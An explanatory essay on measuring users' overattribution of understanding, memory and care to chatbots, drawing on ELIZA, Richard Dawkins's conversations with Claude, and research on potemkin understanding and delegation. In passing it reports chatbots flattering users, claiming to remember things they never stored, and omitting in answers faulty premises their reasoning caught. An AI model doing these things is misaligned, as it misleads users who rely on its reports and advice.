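# Measuring how far users overestimate what an AI understands, remembers and cares about

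## The beliefs being measured and why they might matter

People who talk to an AI system may come to believe that it understands what they say, will remember it next week, or cares how things turn out for them. Each of these beliefs is an attribution, meaning that the user credits the system with a capacity. An attribution can be accurate. It is an overattribution if it credits the system with more than it has, and an underattribution if it credits the system with less. Calling it either one requires a test or a record to compare the belief against. Computer scientists have wondered about such beliefs since the 1960s. The practical question today is whether developers should measure how far users overestimate a system before releasing it, and publish the results.

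### ELIZA and Claude

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a conversation program called ELIZA in the mid-1960s. He explained in detail how it worked in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), partly so that readers would stop being dazzled by it. The program looked for a keyword in the sentence a user typed, cut the sentence up around it and rebuilt the pieces into a reply. A rule for sentences beginning "I am" could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and it would do the same with any other words after "I am". The best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly hands the patient's statements back as questions. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" and the patient will assume the request has a purpose, rather than that the therapist knows nothing about boats.

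Weizenbaum wrote that speakers credit their partner with "background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability", all of which the speakers supply themselves. He reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many or how they were asked. ELIZA also seemed to have a little memory. When "my" was the most important keyword in a sentence, the program saved a reworded copy, and it discarded everything else the user typed. If the user later typed something with no keyword, it could print that copy after the words "EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR" and then delete it.

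The famous story about ELIZA comes from a later paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967). Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. After a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He took this as evidence of how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding. Her request seems like weak evidence of that, because a person typing about private matters may want her employer out of the room whatever she believes about the computer. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to imagine a problem and pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, so users who believed the program understood them would have typed much the same things as users who were only playing along.

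By 1976 Weizenbaum was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". *Weizenbaum's secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) compares this passage with what survives in the archives. Berry and Ciston found several different versions of ELIZA's best-known sample conversation, some edited by hand. Their team had also wondered whether the women in Weizenbaum's accounts were composites, though they have since become fairly sure of the secretary's name. The original evidence for what people now call the ELIZA effect, reading more understanding into a computer's words than is warranted, is therefore a few anecdotes.

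Weizenbaum envisioned how such beliefs could be properly studied. In one design, subjects believe that a human is typing the replies, and the experimenter makes the program worse step by step to find the point at which they stop believing it. In another, subjects know that they are talking to a machine, and the experimenter asks what the conversation has led them to believe about it. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he never intended ELIZA as a chatbot, but as a platform for research on human-machine conversation.

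Sixty years later the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins spent nearly two days talking to Claude, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot, and wrote about it for the website UnHerd in *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry* (Dawkins, 2026). Dawkins gave Claude the text of a novel in progress and thought the replies showed "a level of understanding so subtle, so sensitive, so intelligent" that Dawkins told Claude it must be conscious. Most of the essay is about consciousness, which is a separate matter because one can believe a system understands a novel well and still doubt that it experiences anything.

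Dawkins' essay drew both scorn and sympathy. James Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* treats it as a case of the ELIZA effect, while Haggstrom's *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay* partly defends it. Gleick also notes that Dawkins never shows what Claude wrote about the novel. Without that text, other readers can't tell whether Dawkins' praise was too high. It may have been fair, because a current language model has a means of following a plot, which ELIZA lacked. Believing that a program understood a novel could therefore be a plain error about ELIZA but roughly right about a current model.

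### Understanding, memory and care

Someone who describes a quarrel with her sister and believes the chatbot sees why one remark hurt has a belief about what it understands. People disagree about whether language models understand anything, but some tests of understanding are better than others. Weizenbaum thought a program's ability to keep a conversation going proved little about whether it understood, and proposed testing whether it can draw valid conclusions from what people tell it.

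A belief about memory is easier to check, because the relevant information either reached the system when it was needed or did not. For example, a man might mention his nut allergy on Monday, ask for a dinner menu on Friday, and assume that the menu will allow for it. He is relying on the system still having the allergy information on Friday.

The belief that an AI cares is the hardest of the three to measure. For example, a user who has had a bad day reads "I'm sad to hear you're not doing well" and believes that the system is concerned for her. Dawkins's essay gives an unusually candid example. When restless legs kept him awake, he went back to his conversation with the chatbot, which he had named Claudia, and it replied "I am glad". He took this to suggest that Claudia valued the friendship and missed him, but within a sentence or two he corrected himself, saying that Claudia could not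 miss anyone because a Claude does not exist between messages.

One of these beliefs can easily be true of a system when another is false. For example, a system can store a user's allergy perfectly without caring about anyone. But companies sometimes encourage several of these beliefs at once. Gleick quotes advertising by Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, for bots that "hear you, understand you, and remember you". In its Google app store entry, *Character AI*, the company also promises characters that remember past conversations.

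### How a chatbot replies and what it keeps

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. They then train it further to make helpful answers more likely than other continuations. To produce a reply, the model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Talking to the model does not change it, although a developer may use conversations to train a later one.

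The context window is the text that the model can take into account when it replies, and it has a maximum length. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the earlier replies and any attached documents. If a conversation becomes too long for the window, the software has to cut or summarise part of it, usually the oldest part. A new conversation starts without any of the text from the old one.

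Dawkins (2026) ran into this limit in a follow-up essay, *When Claudia met Claudius*. He opened a second conversation, named that chatbot Claudius, and wanted it to correspond with Claudia, but he had to pass their letters back and forth himself. Claudius could refer to what Claudia had written about Donald Trump only because Dawkins had put it into the conversation. He pictured Claudia's memory as a file that is gone once he deletes it, which was close to correct for a chatbot with no other storage.

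A stored-memory feature is separate software that saves notes about the user, or whole past conversations, outside the context window and copies some of this into the window of a later conversation. The software may never save a user's allergy, or may save it but not retrieve it when the user asks for a menu. A model can also produce "I remember you telling me" when no record exists, simply because those words are a likely continuation, so the sentence is very weak evidence of what the system has kept.

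### Belief, trust, reliance and attachment

Discussions of chatbots tend not to distinguish between several different beliefs. Dawkins is a helpful example because he shows some of them strongly and others hardly at all.

| Term | Meaning | In Dawkins's essays |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Believing that a system has a particular capacity | Credits Claude with subtle understanding of his novel |
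| Anthropomorphism | Ascribing human characteristics to something that is not human, rightly or wrongly | Names the chatbots, and worries about trying their patience |
| Trust | Expecting that one can safely depend on the system | Selective: he tests for flattery and complains about unchecked facts |
| Reliance | Acting on the system's output | Tries Claudius's checks on a broken hearing aid, then sees a specialist |
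| Emotional attachment | Feeling a bond, so that losing the system would hurt | Calls the chatbots friends, and is sad that deletion will end Claudia |

Dawkins was sceptical enough to test whether Claude would flatter him, as he knew chatbots tend to do. He asked one fresh Claude whether Trump was the worst president in American history and another whether he was the best, and got very similar, noncommittal answers. When Claudius's tests failed to revive the hearing aid, a human specialist fixed it at once. Dawkins was also amazed that neither chatbot knew the time in Oxford; they kept wishing him good night in the morning. His surprise looks like a small overattribution, which can be checked because a clock shows whether the chatbots had the time right.

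Dawkins would score near the top of a questionnaire about friendship, but he still got a second opinion about his hearing. People can also rely heavily on a chatbot without feeling anything for it. An accountant, for example, might paste its formulas into a spreadsheet every day.

### From a design feature to harm

The case for worrying about overattribution rests on a causal story:

design feature → belief → behaviour → outcome

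One hypothesis is that a chatbot printing "I admire you" can lead a user to believe that it cares about her, so she follows its advice on a matter where she should have asked someone else and ends up worse off. Each causal step in this sequence needs its own evidence.

**From feature to belief.** *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, lists features that may lead people to see an AI as human-like, including displays of memory about the user, expressions of feeling towards the user and a human-like voice. It adds that some cues do this more than others. The direct way to test a feature is to randomly assign people to versions of a system with or without it and compare what they believe. Comparing existing users can mislead, because beliefs also depend on the person. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers made people more aware of their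 own loneliness, and those people saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human-like. If lonely people are more likely both to hold such beliefs and to fare worse, belief and harm will be correlated even where neither causes the other.

*How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, makes the standard argument that people who overestimate a chatbot's understanding may rely on it too much for legal or mental health questions, while people who underestimate it may ignore useful help. It also describes an experiment in which participants estimated numbers with advice from ChatGPT. Some saw only the chatbot's number, some also got an explanation, and some could ask for one. Getting an explanation and being able to ask for one both made people give the advice more weight, though they gave it less weight when the explanation hinted that the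 advice was poor. This links a design feature to behaviour, but it is an inference that the feature works by changing what people believe about the chatbot.

An AI's features may sometimes change how people behave without changing what they believe about it. In studies from 1994 that Akbulut and colleagues review, people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them even though they knew the computers were machines. Weizenbaum's secretary may be another example. In such cases, correcting beliefs will not help, and a survey of beliefs will not detect the problem.

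Akbulut and colleagues say that human-like AI is most likely to cause harm through users' trust and emotional attachment. Attached users may tell the system things they would tell only a close friend, let it make decisions for them, or feel guilty about needs it does not have. Whether this does damage depends on what follows, such as whether a secret leaks or legal advice turns out to be wrong. Dawkins did not tell Claudia about his doubts that she was conscious, for fear of hurting her feelings. This is a mild form of that misplaced responsibility, and it apparently did him no harm. Akbulut and colleagues also describe the effects of human-like AI as often benign.

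### What would make it a risk metric

The gap between what users believe a system does and what it actually does is psychologically interesting, but a risk metric also needs to account for the consequences of failure. Using invented numbers for the nut allergy, suppose users think there is a 90% chance that a chatbot will take account of an allergy they mentioned last month, and in tests it does so 60% of the time. The signed gap, belief minus yardstick, is 30 percentage points. The gap could be just as large for a favourite band, where a failure would only lead to a dull recommendation.

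Now suppose 1,000 users with allergies ask for a recipe, and 400 get one that ignores the allergy. Of those 400, 300 check the ingredients anyway, but 340 would have checked if their beliefs had been accurate. Overattribution therefore accounts for 40 unchecked recipes, and for fewer than 40 injuries, since some of those recipes will contain no nuts. The 30-point gap doesn't show either number. Calculating them requires the failure rate, the effect of belief on checking, and the harm that follows when nobody checks.

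A measured gap is therefore a risk metric when it predicts this kind of harm for the people who will use the system and a developer can reduce the harm by changing whatever produced the gap. Akbulut and colleagues want developers to weigh the benefits of a human-like feature against the likelihood and severity of harm, and they admit that this weighing is subjective. They also warn that people may not notice their own overreliance, which is a reason to observe what users do as well as ask them about it.

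An average would be a poor summary. If half the users overestimate the chatbot's memory by 30 points and half underestimate it by 30, the mean gap is zero, but the first half may still rely on it to remember things it won't.

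## When a belief about an AI counts as too high

Two people can agree about everything a chatbot does and still disagree about whether one of its users overestimates it. Suppose the user says the chatbot reasons. *Semantic Deception* (2025), a paper on reasoning models that fail at addition, concludes that language models have no genuine capacity to reason and warns that people who think otherwise will overestimate the models' reliability. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that what these models do is a kind of reasoning, and that quick human thinking is often similar. Whether the user overestimates the chatbot depends on which paper is right.

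The verdict on a belief therefore depends on the yardstick, meaning the test or record that one compares it with.

### Memory

A product's records settle most questions about what it remembers. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) suggests asking where the product stores information and how it reuses it, instead of asking "does the model remember me?" A user who thinks a chatbot learns from her chats may be right if the product saved a note, even though the model itself doesn't learn from them.

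Checking a belief about an AI's memory takes two steps. A tester checks whether the product kept a given fact, then runs conversations to measure how often the product uses it in replies that need it. The second result is the better standard for judging the belief, because most users care about whether the product uses the fact when it is needed.

Underestimating what an AI remembers can also harm people. Someone who thinks a chat is deleted when she closes the window may type a secret that the company then keeps in its logs. Lin notes that many of the privacy risks come from what products store outside the model, such as logs and profiles.

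### Understanding

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument that language models understand nothing. It defines meaning as a relation between expressions and the intents people use them to convey. Understanding "Open the window!" means working out from the words that the speaker wants an actual window opened. A system trained only to predict text is given the words without the intents, so on this account it cannot learn the relation, however much text it gets.

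They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and message each other through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is brilliant at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus fails because it has no idea what a stick or a bear is.

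The argument is narrower than people sometimes suppose. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with something else, such as photographs, or even from the unit tests in a collection of code, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give. Developers now train many models on images as well as text and adjust them using people's ratings of their answers, so today's chatbots mostly fall outside the original argument, although one can still doubt that these additions are enough. The argument's point about the listener holds up better, since the catapult reply satisfies A because A makes sense of it, much as ELIZA's users made sense of its replies.

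*Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2025) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" as treating something as if it had beliefs and desires because this predicts its behaviour, without any commitment to those beliefs and desires being real. On this view, a user who believes a chatbot "understands my question" is mistaken only if they keep failing to predict what it will do next.

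Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, offer a third picture, in which a chatbot plays a character. They compare it to an improvising actor because it never commits to one character in advance. At each point in a conversation, a range of characters fits the text so far, and each further reply narrows that range. Users can then talk about what the character wants or believes without supposing that the underlying system wants or believes anything. But even a user who has read the character correctly today may be expecting too much if she expects it to behave the same way next week, in a new conversation with different text.

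This leaves open which test to give. Teachers test students' understanding by asking them to explain a concept, and Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why that works. People misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write it wrongly, so a correct definition rules out that error. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "keystone" for a set of questions that a person could answer correctly only by having the right concept. If a model answers the keystone correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere, it has what they call potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages.

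They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave a correct definition 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly:

| Task | Average potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1 | About 27% |
| Produce an example that meets given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
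| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write one, and then correctly judged that its own lines did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways, but they support this with examples and did not give people the same tasks. The models they tested, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to current systems. The reason for doubting the test still applies, because an exam written for people relies on the test-taker making human mistakes.

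Newer systems can still show an ability in their reasoning and fail to use it in their answers. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave models spatial puzzles, including one about where a falling block will land. A model worked out the right cell, stated it as its conclusion, and then submitted the cell it had picked at the start. *RPCBench* (2026) tested requests for recommendations that rest on a faulty premise. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, about a fifth, the model's reasoning identified the faulty premise but its final answer did not mention it. A tester who read the reasoning would credit these models with more ability than a tester who read only the answers. It seems right to score the answer when that is all the user acts on.

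*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) offers an explanation for this unevenness. In people, the abilities to explain, predict and diagnose tend to occur together, so seeing one is a good reason to expect the others. In a language model, many mechanisms of varying quality contribute to each word, and a bad one can override a good one. A fluent explanation from a model is therefore weaker evidence of other abilities than one from a colleague.

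For a survey of users, success rates on stated tasks are the best candidate to replace the word "understanding", because testers can measure them today. Queloz and Beckmann think this replacement fails for a doctor with an unusual case. Suppose a model scores 95% on a diagnosis benchmark. To judge whether it is right about this patient, the doctor needs its record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the disease, which is what she was asking about. Queloz and Beckmann would look inside the model for mechanisms that reliably track how the disease works. That is a reasonable goal for researchers, but it doesn't give testers a measure they can use now, so the doctor's problem remains a limit on success rates. Lin's notion of functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, fits the use of success rates and leaves open whether the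 system understands as a person does.

### Believing too little

The mathematical results of 2026 are a reason to measure underestimation as well as overestimation. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers. Anyone who still believes that language models can only rearrange existing text, and so could never help prove anything new and important, underestimates them.

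Experts have underestimated AI too. In July 2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who had dismissed such models as too error-prone to be useful but began trying them after that result.

The Riemann proof also shows that whether a belief about an AI is too high can depend on the test. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, says that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested could explain concepts but failed to use them, whereas here the proof was correct but the explanation was useless. The claim that Claude understands the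 Riemann hypothesis is therefore well supported if the test is proving it, but poorly supported if the test is explaining to another mathematician why it is true.

A famous success also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's August 2026 announcement that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens. A comment on the newsletter site Understanding AI pointed out that OpenAI had also tried problems the model did not solve, including the Millennium problems, and guessed that at most 1% to 5% of the attempts succeeded. A user who read the headlines and expected the model to settle any conjecture would have been badly wrong. But the standard for what counts as too high changes quickly. The next month, OpenAI released a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier-Stokes equations.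 A belief that was too high in August could be about right by September, so a measured gap needs a date and a model version.

Underestimating an AI matters when it leads people to ignore good advice. Lin describes a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. The doctors with access to GPT-4 may have underestimated it, or they may have lacked a good way of working with it. The lack of a good method seems to be at least part of the reason. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined the two assessments, and accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, against 75% with conventional resources.

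*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) measured beliefs directly in a task about spotting deception. Participants who thought they were better at the task than the AI strayed further from its judgments, with a correlation of 0.34. Straying from an AI's judgment is only a mistake when the AI is the better judge, and a correlation can't show that the belief caused the difference. Still, we would expect this pattern if underattribution changes decisions.

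### Care

Many people think that caring requires feeling, and no agreed test shows whether a chatbot feels anything. But a user who believes a chatbot cares about her will often expect it to act in certain ways, and testers can check whether it does. In this table, "operator" means the company that runs the product.

| What the user expects | How to check it |
|---|---|
| If I write that I am in danger, it will alert someone | Send such messages from test accounts and record whether anyone outside the chat hears about them |
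| It will put my interest before the operator's | Ask about a paid upgrade that the user plainly doesn't need and count how often the reply advises against it |
| It will ask next week how my operation went | Mention an operation, return a week later and see whether the chatbot raises it |

The tests measure what a user can count on, which is the part of the belief that can put her in danger. They don't show whether the AI has feelings. An automatic filter that calls for help whenever certain words appear would pass the alert test without caring about anyone, and a devoted friend with no phone would fail it.

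Some users hold none of these expectations. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2026, an estimated 800,000 people lost a chatbot they used, and many protested. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, report that these users said they were not confused about what they had been talking to, and that commentators still treated their protests as evidence of delusion. Missing a chatbot is not itself an overattribution, so researchers would have to ask in a survey what the person expected the chatbot to do.

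Users may form several expectations about care at once, because they already have ideas of what a teacher, a friend or a therapist does. Ferrario and colleagues call the resulting error a social misattribution. A user gives a system a social role and wrongly concludes from the conversation that it has the abilities the role requires. Their human example is a popular entomology teacher who agrees to teach the history of music, a subject he barely knows. He plays the clarinet, speaks confidently and gives vague but credible answers, and the class comes to treat him as an expert.

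They suggest that with a chatbot, the process can start from a single correct answer. A user thinks "the system understood that ants and termites are not closely related", and later that it understood this the way an entomologist does. She may then credit it with everything else she expects of an entomologist. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a similar inference, from strong performance on a narrow task to broad competence, and gives the example of people relying on a companion chatbot for safe help during a mental health crisis. People might expect a human therapist to know when to involve someone else, but a chatbot in that role can produce sympathetic sentences even if the product has no way to contact anyone.

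Ferrario and colleagues disagree with Shanahan and colleagues, who presented role-play as a way to avoid anthropomorphism. They think engaging with the role leads users from talking as if the system had an ability, to acting as if it did, to believing that it does. Both could be right about different people. Keeping the idea of role-play in mind probably protects a researcher, while a lonely user who has spent a month with a character may have stopped thinking of it as a role.

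Their own standard is harder to accept. They count a role as unwarranted when the system's basic function, which they take to be predicting the next token, does not support it. Applied strictly, this standard would make almost any demanding role a misattribution, including "competent mathematician", and that is hard to defend given the Riemann proof. It seems better to list the abilities a role requires and test each one.

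### Putting numbers on the gap

Once a belief has become a prediction, it can go on the same scale as the yardstick. For user *i* and capacity *k*, let *b* be the chance of success that the user believes in and *s* the rate of success that testers observe. The signed gap is

g = b − s

A positive gap is an overattribution, and a negative gap is an underattribution. Both numbers have to be probabilities for the same event, so a rating of 5 out of 7 for "understands me" cannot be used. The test cases also need to resemble what users ask for.

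Two summaries are more useful than an average. One is the share of users whose gap on a capacity exceeds some tolerance *t*:

share = (number of users with g > t) ÷ (number of users)

The other gives each capacity a weight *w* for how much harm a mistaken belief about it could do, and adds up the positive gaps only:

H = sum over capacities of w × max(g, 0)

Take an invented user, Ana, and a chatbot with no stored memory and no means of contacting anyone.

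| Capacity | Belief | Observed rate | Signed gap | Weight | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts someone if she writes that she is in danger | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Works out what she means by a vague request | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recalls a fact from last month's chat | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Ana's mean signed gap is (0.6 − 0.1 + 0.3) ÷ 3, or 0.27. Ignoring the minus sign gives a mean absolute gap of 0.33. Either figure could also describe someone mildly too optimistic about everything, so a reader can't tell from either one that Ana thinks help will probably come when it never will.

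Ben believes the chances are 0, 1.0 and 0.6. His gaps are 0, +0.2 and +0.6, so his mean signed gap is 0.27, the same as Ana's. But Ben knows that the chatbot won't alert anyone, and his harm-weighted sum is 0.8 against Ana's 6.3. Averaging over users hides the same problem. If 10 users in 100 share Ana's belief about alerts and the other 90 share Ben's, the mean gap on that item is only 0.06, even though the gap exceeds a tolerance of 0.2 for 10% of users. Expected calibration error and AUC, two standard statistics for comparing confidence with outcomes, have no term for harm either.

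The weight of 10 is a judgment, and a different weight would change the result. Ignoring negative gaps is also a judgment. It stops Ana's underestimate about vague requests from offsetting her mistake about alerts, but it also gives no weight to the harm of believing too little. Bye and Kuhlmann object that institutions tend to treat overestimation as the main danger without accounting for what users lose when institutions correct it, and argue that errors in both directions do harm. A developer could partly answer this objection by reporting a second sum for the negative gaps, with its own weights, and stating who chose them.

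The sign of a gap also depends on how the question is worded. The user who types a secret because she thinks the chat will vanish has a negative gap on "keeps what I tell it", so H would miss her mistake. Rewording the capacity as "deletes what I tell it when I close the window" makes her gap positive. Whoever writes the questions has to work out which mistake is dangerous for each one.

### When a small gap changes a decision

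Even a well-chosen weight works only if harm grows steadily with the gap, and often it won't. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. She picks the option with the best balance of success and effort. In their main example, she succeeds 75% of the time on her own and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. They then suppose she believes the AI's rate is 70%, a gap of only 0.05.

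Their numbers illustrate the effect for a worker who can't spot the AI's errors and so has no reason to check. She gains 8 units if the task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails, a difference of 14. Handing the task over lowers her chance of success by 0.10, an average loss of 1.4 units, but saves her the effort of doing it. She should hand it over only if avoiding that effort is worth more than 1.4 units to her. If she believes the AI succeeds 70% of the time, she thinks her chance of success falls by only 0.05, an average loss of 0.7 units, and she hands the task over whenever avoiding the effort is worth more than 0.7.

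| Effort of doing the task herself | Believes 0.60 | Believes 0.65 (true) | Believes 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Does it herself | Does it herself | Does it herself |
| 1.0 | Does it herself | Does it herself | Hands it over |
| 2.0 | Does it herself | Hands it over | Hands it over |
| 3.0 | Hands it over | Hands it over | Hands it over |

The overestimate changes nothing for workers whose effort costs 0.5, 2.0 or 3.0. It leads the worker at 1.0 to hand the task to the AI instead of doing it herself, and her chance of success drops from 75% to 65%. The underestimate of 0.60 leads the worker at 2.0 to do a task that she would have been better off handing over. For workers who can check the AI's output, overestimating the AI also makes checking seem less worthwhile, since they expect to find fewer errors.

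These parameters were chosen rather than measured from real workers, and real people probably don't switch so cleanly. But developers can use the model to look for users whose beliefs fall on the wrong side of the threshold at which they would act differently. Ana's belief about alerts is dangerous if it leads her to write to the chatbot instead of phoning someone. If she would phone anyway, the same gap of 0.6 does little damage.

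Some harm in the model involves no gap. The worker at 2.0 who knows the AI's true success rate still hands the task over, because the effort she saves matters more to her than the extra failures. Each failure harms her employer more than it harms her, and the employer ends up worse off. Correcting her belief would not help, since it is already accurate.

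## Questionnaires and other instruments

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model represents the worker's belief as a number, but researchers studying real users have to ask them what they believe, or infer it from what they write and do. Researchers can choose from many instruments, though most were built for other purposes. Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)*, report that six years of papers from a conference on virtual agents contained 89 questionnaires in 81 studies, and that 76% of the questionnaires appeared in only one paper.

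### Ratings of minds

Much of the research on how people see the minds of machines goes back to an online survey that was mostly about people and animals. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked respondents to compare 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included a frog, a five-month-old baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God, the respondent, and a "sociable" robot called Kismet. Each version of the survey covered one of 18 capacities, such as "remembering things" or "understanding how others are feeling", and asked which character was more capable of it. Respondents answered on a five-point scale, from "much more" for one character to "much more" for the other, with "both equally" in the middle.

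Researchers use factor analysis to find questionnaire items whose answers rise and fall together, and to replace many answers with scores on a few underlying factors. An item's loading on a factor, usually between −1 and 1, shows how strongly answers to that item are related to the factor.

Gray and colleagues obtained two factors from 2,399 completed surveys. Hunger (0.97), fear and pain had the highest loadings on the first, which they called experience. Self-control (0.97), morality and memory (0.91) had the highest loadings on the second, which they called agency. Understanding how others are feeling also loaded mainly on agency (0.83). The 18 capacities did not include caring about someone. The closest was morality, which included "trying to do the right thing".

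These scores are only relative. Even if people rated Kismet above the frog at remembering things in every comparison, we wouldn't know whether anyone thought Kismet could recall a conversation from last week.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argued that this method reveals how people compare beings, and not how they divide up mental life. They had each participant rate a single character on 40 capacities instead. In their first study 200 people rated a beetle and 205 rated a robot. People disagree about what beetles and robots can do, which let the researchers see which capacities people grant or deny together. This produced three factors:

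- body, including hunger, pain and tiredness
- heart, including embarrassment, guilt and love
- mind, including remembering things, recognising someone and seeing

Three further studies gave the same result, including one with 21 entities that ranged from an adult to a stapler. But the factors depend on how researchers pose the question. When Weisman and colleagues compared characters instead, they found experience and agency again, even with their own 40 capacities.

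In the 2007 survey, remembering things and understanding feelings belonged to the same factor, but in Weisman and colleagues' first study, remembering loaded 0.71 on mind and understanding feelings loaded 0.72 on heart. A developer who published a single "agency" score for a chatbot would therefore average two beliefs that its users may hold separately. Reporting the answers to each item would be safer. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, have since used 40 such items, with seven-point scales, to ask people about language models.

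### Impressions of a robot, and tendencies of a person

Robotics researchers wanted something quicker to fill in. In 2009 Christoph Bartneck and three colleagues published the Godspeed questionnaires, which people complete after meeting a robot. The Anthropomorphism questionnaire consists of five pairs of opposites, and the respondent marks a point from 1 to 5 between them:

- fake and natural
- machinelike and humanlike
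- unconscious and conscious
- artificial and lifelike
- moving rigidly and moving elegantly

The score is normally the average of the marks for each pair, so a robot with marks of 4, 3, 2, 3 and 5 scores 3.4. A robot that moves gracefully can therefore get the same score as a clumsy one that seems conscious. None of the pairs concerns memory. The closest pair to caring is "unkind" and "kind", which is in a separate questionnaire on likeability.

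The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) measures how prone a person is to anthropomorphize. *Who Sees Human?* (Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley, 2010) introduced it as a measure of a stable tendency that predicts, among other things, how much moral concern and trust people extend to an agent. Respondents answer 15 questions about animals, natural things and devices, such as "to what extent does the average robot have consciousness?", on a scale from 0 to 10, for a total score between 0 and 150. Another 15 questions, such as how lethargic the average camera is, serve as controls.

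*Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory-of-mind in brain and behaviour* reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80 for its main items and 0.58 for its control items. Alpha is a standard measure of reliability that is high when people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. It doesn't measure accuracy, since people can be consistently wrong.

A person's general tendency to anthropomorphize, which the IDAQ measures, is a poor guide to what they think of a particular product. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, a study of attitudes to robot pets, IDAQ scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in how alive people found the robots and about 4% of the variation in how open they were to having one as a companion. The IDAQ is more useful for checking that two groups of test users are similar to begin with.

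### Empathy and feeling understood

*Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* (Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues, 2024) presents the scale that comes closest to measuring users' beliefs about what an AI understands and cares about. The researchers developed 100 items from interviews with experts, then cut them to ten by testing them on several hundred participants, using scenarios in which a system behaved with more or less empathy. Users respond on 101-point sliders from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

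Six of the items form a factor called emotional responsiveness, which includes "The system sympathized with me" and "The system showed interest in me". The other four form a factor called understanding and trust. Three of these are about whether the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and the fourth is "I trusted the system". Answers to the four items evidently correlate, but combining them is a problem for measuring overattribution, because a chatbot from a trusted brand could score higher on understanding without understanding anything better.

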